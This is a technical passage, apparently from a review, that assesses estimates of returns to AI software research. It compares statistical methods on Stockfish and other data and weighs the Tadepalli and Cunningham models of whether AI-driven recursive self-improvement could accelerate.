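Whitfill and Wu then replaced total research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more large experiments.

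The next table uses their production function to show how much research input would rise if a lab had 100 times as much labour and the same compute. Compute starts with a weight of two-thirds.

| σ | Rise in research input from 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 20-fold | None |
| 1 | 4.6-fold | None |
| 0.89 | 3.6-fold | About 30-fold |
| 0 | None | No rise |

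The value of 0.89 comes from a robustness check in which Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike 2.58. It is not clearly different from 1, however. Restricting the data to 2020 and later gives 1.49. In the version with large experiments, the estimate was close to zero or negative in most checks.

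A σ just below 1 rules out an endless acceleration unless ideas get easier to find, but it makes little difference at first. Even with 100 times as much labour, the lab would get most of the benefit it would have if σ were exactly 1.

It isn't clear which version to believe. The first uses better data, but adding the size of the labs' training runs to its equation drastically changed the estimate of σ. The estimate shouldn't have changed if the first version described research correctly. Both versions also treat all labour as the same, although a better researcher might learn more from each experiment.

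The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each lab's notable models and assumed that research compute was always a third of that total, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Their method gives about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, which would cost roughly $30 million, but OpenAI's research compute budget was about $1 billion in 2024 alone.

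If the error were the same proportion every year, it would change only the constant in the equation and would not bias σ. But the error may well have grown as labs ran more experiments and trained more models they never released. The problem is worse for the version with large experiments, which calculates the number of experiments as research compute divided by training compute. A fixed ratio of one to three therefore means the number never changed at any lab. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why this version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

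Randomized experiments would avoid many of these problems. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how much software progress each group makes. That would show how much compute matters without relying on company budgets or prices, although only a few companies could afford to run the test at frontier scale.

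## How the estimation method changes the result

The statistical method can change the estimate even when the measures of output and effort stay the same. Using the same data on a chess engine, Erdil and colleagues got an r of 2.4 by dividing growth rates and 0.825 by maximum likelihood, which allows for random variation and uneven growth. Five of the methods they compare are relevant here.

To see where the gap comes from, suppose a program follows the Jones law exactly, with λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, the maximum likelihood estimates for the chess engine. The true r is then 0.82. Research effort grows by 0.23 log points a year, and efficiency grows by an average of 0.55 a year over ten years. Under the law, that average requires efficiency growth of about 1.6 log points a year at the start and 0.3 at the end. The example has no random variation, so any error comes from the estimation method.

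### Methods that compare growth rates

In the example, the growth-ratio method gives 0.55/0.23, or 2.4, almost three times the true value. The returns to research effort depend on accumulated effort, but the method uses the growth of yearly effort. The two grow at the same rate only on the steady path. The example program started with little accumulated research, so its accumulated effort, discounted for duplication, grew 13.7-fold in ten years, while its yearly effort, discounted the same way, grew only 2.5-fold.

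The error would eventually disappear, because growth in the example is falling towards a steady rate of 0.19 log points a year. But when λ is small, rising effort does little to sustain progress, and progress approaches its steady path slowly. Near that path, the remaining gap takes about eight years to halve. Erdil and colleagues show that the growth ratio becomes accurate when λ is large and effort rises continuously, even if neither series grows exponentially.

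Bloom and colleagues used a two-period formula, which compares research productivity at the start and end of a period:

β = [ln(g₁/I₁^λ) − ln(g₂/I₂^λ)] / (ln A₂ − ln A₁)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of output at the two times. The researcher has to supply a value for λ, which Bloom and his co-authors set to 1. The researcher also needs growth rates at particular moments, which are noisy. Averaging growth over several years reduces the noise but introduces a bias, because A keeps rising during each period.

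The table applies these methods to the invented series.

| Method | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.82 |
| Growth ratio | 2.4 |
| Two-period formula, one-year windows, correct λ | 0.91 |
| Two-period formula, five-year windows, correct λ | 1.2 |
| Two-period formula, one-year windows, λ set to 1 | 1.5 |
| Two-period formula, five-year windows, λ set to 1 | 2.0 |

Lengthening the windows from one year to five moves the estimate across the threshold, even with the correct λ. The bias is much smaller in the study of the US economy, where the windows were a decade long but almost a century apart. Erdil and colleagues estimate it at a few per cent. They still recommend never using the formula, because anyone with enough data for it could use a better method.

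### Methods that fit a whole series

Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns it into an equation that ordinary linear regression can fit:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln I + error

The researcher divides the series into short intervals and calculates growth, the starting level of A and average effort for each. With monthly data from the invented program, the regression would give an r of about 0.8, close to the true value.

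The regression is harder to use on real series because output sometimes stays flat or falls during an interval, and a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, for example, so Erdil and colleagues did not use the regression there. Longer intervals can average out the declines, but effort then changes more within each interval, which makes the approximation worse.

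Maximum likelihood avoids this problem by adding the random term before taking logarithms. In its simplest form, the equation is

dA/A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ dt + σ·A^(−β/2)·I^(λ/2) dW

The first term is the Jones law. In the second, dW is a small random step that averages zero, and σ sets the size of these steps. The exponents in the second term are half those in the first because more research effort acts like more research time. If λ is 1, a month with four times the research effort should be like four ordinary months, with four times the expected progress but only twice the typical random deviation, since good and bad luck partly cancel out.

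The estimate is the combination of λ, β, θ and σ that makes the observed changes in A most probable. This method works best with dozens or hundreds of observations, and output can fall as well as rise.

The weakness is that the researcher has to describe the randomness correctly. Erdil and colleagues considered one model in which each unit of research has its own luck and another in which all research at a given moment shares the same luck. The two models predict the same average progress and differ only in the size of the random term, but they give substantially different estimates of λ, β and r.

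Bayesian updating uses the same kind of equation but adds a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown values before seeing the data:

probability of the values given the data ∝ prior × probability of the data given the values

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With plenty of data, the prior hardly matters and the result is close to the maximum likelihood estimate. Bayesian updating also works when there are fewer observations than unknowns, but the result then depends on the prior because the data can't determine every unknown.

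### Progress in the Stockfish chess engine

The chess estimates come from Stockfish, an open-source program that many people improve by submitting small changes. Elo, a rating scale based on game results, measures its strength. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of its rating between 2013 and 2024, which is far more detailed data than any AI field has.

They converted ratings into compute saved with the formula

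A = exp(ΔElo/143)

where ΔElo is the gain over the first version. A gain of 99 points is therefore equivalent to twice as much computing time. The 143 agrees with tests by the Stockfish project, which *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces. A version that ran 1% faster gained about 1.43 points in longer games and 2.10 in short ones.

Using the short-game figure would change the constant to 210 and lower every estimate of r by about a third. The conversion also extrapolates well beyond those tests, in which the largest speedup was 16%. Growth of 55% a year for a decade multiplies efficiency at least 80-fold. A speedup adds fewer points in longer games, where the engine plays better, so it may have added more points when Stockfish was weaker. If so, the fixed constant exaggerates early progress, which makes β too high and r too low.

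Erdil and colleagues measure research input as the average number of tests completed each day on Fishtest over the previous 30 days. Fishtest is a network of computers that checks whether proposed changes improve the engine. Volunteers lend many of these computers, so the measure reflects experimental compute as well as programmers' work. That limits what chess can show about a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed.

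Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, which gives the growth ratio of 2.4. (If those are ordinary percentages, the ratio in log points is 2.1.) The maximum-likelihood results are lower:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

Doubling the number of tests raised the pace of progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency lowered it by about 28%. The standard errors come from refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. The estimate of r is slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data do not rule out a value above 1. If the model is right, though, a value of 2.4 fits the data poorly.

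The two methods give different estimates for the same reason as in the invented example. The growth ratio assumes that 23% growth in testing could sustain a pace of 55% a year indefinitely. Maximum likelihood uses the timing of the gains and attributes much of the average to early progress that was too fast to last. At an r of 0.825, the same growth in testing would eventually sustain only about 19% a year.

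Later ratings also show a slowdown. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists Stockfish's long-game rating as 3,289 in February 2018, 3,534 in February 2021, 3,607 in June 2023 and 3,627 in January 2026. The yearly gain fell from about 82 points in the first three years to 8 in the last two and a half. Part of that fall may come from the rating scale, because the best engines draw most of their games, so real improvements affect results less.

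### The jump in 2020

In August 2020, Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions, replacing rules that experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of more than 80 points in short games. A gain of 80 points is equivalent to 1.75 times as much compute with the constant of 143, or 1.46 times as much with the short-game constant.

Under a model with normally distributed random steps, a jump like the one in 2020 is almost impossible. The model can fit the jump only by making ordinary fluctuations too large or by distorting λ and β. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions that allows rare, large upward jumps. Even in simulations of their fitted model, jumps that large were uncommon.

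The idea came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and developers later adapted it for Stockfish. Fishtest's records don't include the original research. The model treats the jump as luck, although some of it came from work in another field.

Erdil and colleagues also repeated their check of whether research input helps to explain progress, and got a p-value of 0.004, compared with 0.13 for US productivity. They then fitted the model to the first 80% of the observations and used it to predict the rest. Including the number of tests made the remaining data about 16 times as probable. The choice of cutoff weakens this evidence, because they picked 80% so that the 2020 jump would fall in the first part. With an earlier cutoff, the comparison depended mainly on which model happened to allow for large jumps.

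Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its results for other fields because the data are better, and calls it weak evidence against runaway growth.

### The same ratio from raw ratings

The output metric still matters more than the method. Growth of 0.55 log points a year is about 79 rating points. Stockfish's rating in short games was about 3,500 in 2023, so 79 points is a rise of roughly 2.2% a year. Dividing by 23% growth in testing gives

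r = 0.022/0.23 ≈ 0.1

Changing the estimation method lowered r from 2.4 to 0.825, about a factor of three. Changing the output metric from compute saved to raw ratings lowers the growth ratio by a factor of about 24, but the exponent c rises by the same factor, so c·r stays at 2.4. A better statistical method can correct for slowing growth, but it can't determine how much a rating point is worth.

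### Bayesian estimates from one observation

Most fields lack records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing on the subject. The table shows input growth in log points a year, as implied by the paper's growth ratios.

| Field | Time for output to double | Input growth | Growth ratio | Bayesian median of r | 90% interval |
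|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. SAT solvers have the highest r, even though they improved more slowly than the two AI fields, because the number of researchers working on them grew by only about 8% a year.

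Erdil and colleagues also report the only interval entirely above 1, but its output figure is a rough guess. A study of SAT solvers had concluded that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law to estimate that the solvers doubled in efficiency every two years. If the doubling had taken three years, the growth ratio would be 2.8 instead of 4.17.

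λ and β each have a prior with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. Together these imply a prior for r with a median of 1 and an interval from 0.03 to 37.5. For computer vision, a single observation narrows that interval from a 1,400-fold range to a threefold one.

A single average growth rate can't determine r, because almost any r can fit it if growth started fast enough. Computer vision's average fits an r of exactly 1 if λ is 0.392, as in chess, and growth fell from about 2.1 log points a year in 2012 to 0.7 in 2022. We can't tell from the average whether growth slowed like this.

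The prior on the starting growth rate also makes such a history unlikely. Erdil and colleagues set the typical starting rate to r times the growth rate of research input, which is the rate on the steady path, because many fields show exponential growth in both effort and output. This choice means the medians are not independent support for the growth ratios, since both methods favour steady growth. If the only data on Stockfish had been its average progress, the same procedure would probably have given an r of about 2 instead of 0.825.

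The prior also pulls estimates towards 1. It has little effect for computer vision but lowers the estimate for linear programming from 1.51 to 1.08. Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of starting growth rate matters a great deal, and that the model tends to explain slower progress partly by lower returns.

Ho and Whitfill used the same method to estimate returns for language models, so that result depends on similar assumptions. Chan and colleagues quote updated 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, both of which include 1.

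### Collinearity

The US productivity data could not separate λ from β because output and effort rose together, a problem called collinearity. If both grow exponentially, their logarithms are perfectly correlated, and a regression can recover the ratio λ/β but neither exponent. With n observations and a correlation of ρ between the logarithms, the effective number of observations for separating the exponents is about

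n × (1 − ρ²)

With 255 observations, a correlation of 0.9 between research input and software performance leaves the equivalent of about 48 observations for estimating returns, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves about 5. The Stockfish data gave a more precise estimate because the amount of testing rose and fell while the engine improved, which made the two less correlated.

The growth ratio is accurate when growth is steady, but the exponents λ and β are then hard to estimate. Uneven growth in the data makes them easier to estimate but also makes the ratio misleading.

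The pace of an acceleration depends on the individual values of λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. With a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. With a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.28, r is still 1.4, but the same speedup would take about 4.5 years.

These cases can barely be distinguished using the data. In the original Bayesian estimates for computer vision, the 90% interval for λ is 0.29 to 6.0. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic and hope that r is reliable even though its components aren't.

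### When progress attracts effort

All five methods treat research effort as a cause of progress, but progress can also attract effort. Investors put more money into AI when models improve, and programmers may work more on a chess engine when new ideas are succeeding. As an extreme example, suppose efficiency would grow by 50% a year whatever researchers did, and funders raise spending by 50% a year in response. The growth ratio would be 1, even though the extra spending achieved nothing.

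Regression and maximum-likelihood estimates of λ can also be too low, because programmers may run more tests when progress stalls, making effort highest when growth is lowest. Erdil and colleagues did not correct for either effect and say this could overturn their finding that testing speeds up chess progress.

Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing effort. For example, if a company lent Fishtest a thousand computers because they were idle, the number of tests would rise for a reason unrelated to how promising chess research looked. Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable instrument with enough data. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute to research teams, which would remove the problem.

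### When output accelerates

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 depends on assuming steady growth. This assumption is hardest to defend for 2026, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times as fast as before.

The methods would give very different results if software progress sped up. Suppose it became seven times as fast while yearly research effort doubled and kept its old growth rate. The growth ratio for the fast period would be seven times the ratio for the slow one, although the Jones law treats r as a constant. In the two-period formula with λ at 1, research productivity would have risen 3.5-fold, so β would be negative, as if ideas were getting easier to find. A maximum-likelihood model that allows upward jumps could attribute much of the change to luck and leave its estimate of r almost unchanged.

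Help from AI could raise the growth ratio even if returns had not changed. Suppose that r is 0.96, λ is 1 and a lab's own research effort grows by 1.15 log points a year. AI tools then suddenly quadruple the lab's effective effort. Over the next year, software would improve by about 2.2 log points instead of 1.1. A forecaster who divided that improvement by the growth of staff and compute alone would get an r of 1.9. Counting AI's work too would lower the estimate to about 0.85, slightly below the true value of 0.96 because progress takes time to catch up with a sudden rise in effort.

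OpenAI's loss record gives values for successive models instead of a single average, so researchers could in principle fit it the way Erdil and colleagues fitted the chess data. They would also need a matching record of the company's research effort, including work done by AI, and that effort would have to vary enough to separate λ from β.

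## Efficiency and capability as two separate outputs

Even with better data and statistics, forecasters would still have a single number, A, for everything that software progress achieves. Some economists doubt that one number is enough, because cheaper copies and more capable models help research in different ways. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lists three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. (Charles Jones, who proposed the law of motion, is a different economist.) Tadepalli treats the first two as separate outputs, each with its own returns and threshold.

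### Research as a set of tasks

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks. A fixed number of human researchers, L, can do any of them, but AI can do only a share, α, which is its capability. Efficiency is how much AI accomplishes on those tasks with each unit of compute. Multiplying efficiency by a fixed stock of compute gives X, the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. A model that writes better code with the same compute has become more efficient rather than more capable, because AI could already do the task.

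The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. If people do the human-only tasks and AI does the rest, research input is

I = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. The table uses Tadepalli's main value, 0.61, and shows research input as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve without AI.

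| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 206 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | about 134,000 |

Improving efficiency alone eventually adds little to research input because people still have to do the remaining tasks, which economists call the Baumol effect. When AI can do half the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour increases research input by only about a third. Gains from improving capability alone also shrink, because the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. With AI labour at 10 times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing.

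Suppose that a 1% rise in A increases AI labour by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. Progress then keeps accelerating, with compute and staff fixed, only if

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling in the table's last column doubles for that same doubling of input. In the long run, the lower of the two limits the rate of progress. If r_C were 3 and r_E were 0.9, progress would eventually slow down for lack of AI labour.

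Tadepalli estimates both returns with the growth-ratio method. For r_C, the numerator is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, and the denominator is (1−σ) times the growth rate of research input.

When both conditions hold, A becomes infinite at a finite date, though Ord's objection about generation time applies here too.

### From time horizons to automated tasks

Forecasters can't observe the automated share directly, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic sorted its own research into 378 categories but released only overall figures. Tadepalli therefore estimates the share from METR's time horizon, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer.

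To estimate how much research work lies in long tasks, Tadepalli assumes that task lengths have a Pareto tail, so the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With a horizon of h, the human-only share is then proportional to h^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work and leaves 2^(−1.31), or about 40%.

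The horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023, and software accounts for 46% of that growth. Software therefore shrinks the human-only share by 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 log points a year. Staff at leading labs grew by 0.86 log points a year, so the rate needed is 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.34. Dividing the first rate by the second, before rounding, gives an r_C of 3.45.

That is a comfortable margin, but k is estimated from very few tasks. METR has measured human times for 96 of the tasks Tadepalli uses. Only 15 of those take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5. Fitting the tail from one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. The tasks also come from a benchmark, so k may reflect METR's choice of tasks more than how researchers spend their time.

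Nobody has estimated σ for AI research either. Tadepalli takes his value of σ, 0.61, from a model of the whole economy. If σ were zero, so that research needed every task in fixed proportions, r_C would be 1.35.

Anthropic's figures suggest slower automation than the formula does. In METR's suite, 74% of working hours are in tasks longer than four hours. With a 12-hour horizon, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, the formula leaves about 18% of the work to people. But the share of Anthropic's research that needed only high-level supervision was 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If the rest counts as human-only work, the human-only share shrank by 0.70 log points a year. Replacing the time-horizon estimate with this rate, while keeping the same software share, gives an r_C of 0.96.

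This check is rough because it uses five months of data from one company, and because AI can often do work that people still supervise closely. Even so, it makes the 3.45 figure for capability returns look less secure.

### How often both conditions hold

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth of 0.92 log points a year by the same 0.86 and gets an r_E of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed.

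Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns, r_E | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns, r_C | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median for r_C is well below the central estimate because the central values of k and σ are towards the top of their ranges.

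Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The ranking of the two returns is more robust, with efficiency returns lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

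### Weights, periods and missing experiments

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates. The rate at which inference prices fall at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond (1.17) gets half the weight, because it comes closest to what the model needs. That estimate covers only a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli adds three estimates based on training compute, each weighted one-sixth: language models (0.99), computer vision (0.92) and the part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale (0.09).

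There is no standard way to choose such weights, and reasonable alternatives put r_E on either side of 1.

| How the rates are combined | Efficiency growth in log points a year | r_E |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Equal weights | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Inference prices only | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training estimates only | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Tadepalli's weights, without the 0.09 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
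| Tadepalli's weights, averaging the logarithms | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The 0.09 figure is the hardest to justify, because it leaves out all scale-dependent gains. Tadepalli suggests that regulators who wanted to prevent an explosion could target efficiency, since lowering r_E by about 6% would be enough in the central case. But every alternative in the table changes r_E by more than 6%.

The interval for r_E is also too narrow. Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source but ignores the disagreement between sources, even though the highest rate is 13 times the lowest. The resulting 95% range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes one of the four rates used to calculate it. A wider range would strengthen Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the most important thing to measure, but it would make the 49% even less informative.

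Tadepalli acknowledges that the growth rates come from different periods. The rate for language models covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures begin in late 2022, when labs were hiring quickly. Dividing 0.99 by staff growth gives 1.15, while dividing it by the growth in language-model papers, about 0.58, gives 1.7.

The model's most serious omission is experimental compute. The model includes only the compute that the lab uses to run automated researchers, so their work never has to wait for an experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives conflicting estimates, so the omission could be harmless or decisive. With Ho and Whitfill's measure of research input and their correction for fixed compute, Tadepalli's r_E falls to 0.27 and r_C to 0.86, so both conditions fail.

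Tadepalli's model also leaves out two ways research could speed up. It treats an AI with better research judgment than any human as only more efficient at choosing directions. And it assumes some work can only ever be done by humans, so the conditions don't apply to fully automated research.

### How a feedback loop gains strength

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also separates algorithms from capability, but it represents capability with an index, C, that directly raises research productivity. In its model, A is training efficiency, and training compute stays fixed.

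Elasticities multiply along the loop from algorithms to capability and back. For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and each 1% increase in capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.3%, then a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by 0.6% through this loop.

Separate loops add together. Algorithms also affect later discoveries directly, because each advance changes what is left to find. In the Jones law this direct effect on the absolute pace of improvement, dA/dt, is 1 − β. Progress accelerates if

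(1 − β) + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

If β is 0.5 in the example, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The pace of improvement then rises slightly faster than A, so the growth rate increases.

### The 15% threshold

To use this condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as

r × (rise in research input per ECI point) × (ECI points per log point of A) > 1

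They take r to be 1 because they assume that training efficiency and research input have both tripled every year. For the last factor, they compare the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. Each log point of compute adds about 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. Each ECI point must therefore raise research input by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

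The threshold can also be calculated in one step, by dividing the growth of research input (1.1) by the ECI points that software adds each year. Tripling efficiency every year adds 1.1 × 6.5, or about 7.1 points. If software added more points per year, the threshold would be lower. The table keeps the growth of research input at threefold a year. The two middle rows convert Ho and colleagues' estimates to the public ECI scale, on which one unit of their index equals roughly 30 points.

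| Estimate of software progress | ECI points a year | Rise in research input needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency triples each year | 7 | 15% |
| Software's part of ECI growth, whole period | 9 | 12% |
| Software's part of ECI growth, since April 2024 | 13 | 9% |
| Efficiency rises tenfold each year | 15 | 7% |

The third row assumes that compute's contribution didn't change in 2024. Growth also wasn't steady during the period it covers, so the growth-ratio method is less reliable there. The same problem affects every use of recent data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, caused by reasoning models.

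### Where the 9% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect of capability on research by comparing two dates. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and a survey of Anthropic's staff put their productivity with AI at about four times what it would be without it. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

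The fourfold figure is for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) judged Opus 4.8 to be no more capable than Mythos Preview, so the gap that produced the fourfold gain may have been wider than 16 points. If the gap was 20 points, the rise was 7% per point.

The larger problem is that it's unclear what staff meant by "four times." Anthropic reported that the answers varied widely, and that faster work on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount because testing promising ideas also takes compute. It estimated that overall progress sped up less than twofold.

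Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the strictest meaning of "4x more productive", in which AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast. It calls that very unlikely and gives a guess of about 1.55 times as fast instead. It also gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research and experimental compute the remaining 0.45. The table spreads each version over the same 16 points.

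| Measure of AI's help | Rise over 16 points | Rise per point |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer, treated as total research input | 4-fold | 9% |
| Survey answer, applied only to labour | 2.15-fold | 4.9% |
| Redwood's guess, treated as total research input | 1.55-fold | 2.8% |
| Redwood's guess, applied only to labour | 1.27-fold | 1.5% |

The condition concerns total research input, which the second and fourth rows match better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so 9% is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. Other evidence is no stronger. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day implies that productivity more than doubled. METR (2026) explains that accurate experiments on researchers' productivity are very hard to run, and advises caution with self-reports.

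### Why the return may be rising

The 9% is an average since early 2025, so it would understate the current return if newer models add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues think newer models do, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Staff surveys point in the same direction. According to a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, 16 Anthropic employees put their average productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the level without AI. The figure of 4 times for Mythos Preview is 59% higher. If Mythos Preview were only three ECI points better than Opus 4.6, that increase would meet the 15% threshold. However, the samples are small, and the two surveys used different kinds of average.

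In a wider survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. They forecast a multiplier of 2.5 for March 2027, which would be a 25% gain, down from 54% the year before.

Spending on AI labour is another reason for the return to capability to rise. If a lab's effective AI workforce is the number of copies times C^γ, the return to capability is γ times the share of the research budget spent on running AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates of γ, with capability measured by the ECI, run from about 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to meet the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. Even a 9% return would require at least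 29% of the budget, which is another sign that 9% is too high for today's labs.

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to human research in its assessment of the model. It later judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress caused by AI.

According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated in November that AI assistance had caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. By that estimate, if progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI assistance alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR considered the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence before publication.

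### Narrow and broad capabilities

The ECI covers many kinds of work, but the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones don't, especially if algorithmic work is easy to check and other work lacks good training data. A broad index would then miss part of the acceleration. It could also rise because models got better at tasks that contribute nothing to AI research.

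Even within AI research, AI may help with some tasks more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would fall by only half. The resulting acceleration would be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". A growth spurt could satisfy their condition for a while and then end, because the condition describes the strength of the loop at one moment.

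### Why the two papers reach different results

A 9% return gives a product of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, which is below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. METR's note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the calibration as a very loose first draft.

| | Tadepalli | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* |
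|---|---|---|
| Capability | Time horizon, converted to a share of tasks | ECI |
| Efficiency growth | 0.92, half from inference prices | 1.10, from training compute |
| Growth of research input | 0.86, staff only | 1.10, staff and compute |
| AI's effect on research | Calculated from a model of tasks | Reported by staff |
| Combining the two kinds of progress | The lower return decides | Loops add together |
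| Central result | 1.07 | 0.56 |

Part of the gap comes from the denominator, since Tadepalli's r_E would be 0.84 if research input grew at 1.10 log points a year. Most of the rest comes from the link between AI and research. Tadepalli assumes that doubling efficiency doubles AI labour, an exponent c of 1. The survey answers imply a c of 0.56, because people still do much of the work. Davidson and Houlden's c of 2, which applies to fully automated research, would require each ECI point to raise research input by 36%.

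The two rules for combining progress also apply to different questions. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop for inference efficiency, which could push the total above 1 when the capability loop is below 1 on its own. They suspect that this loop is currently weak, because when METR funded agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents' results stopped improving after a few thousand dollars of spending.

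Tadepalli's rule describes the limit as A grows very large, where the scarcer of capability and AI labour limits research progress. Before that limit, acceleration in the model depends on a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the scarcer one. Strong capability growth could therefore speed up research for a time even with an r_E below 1, because the lab could use its existing AI labour on each newly automated task.

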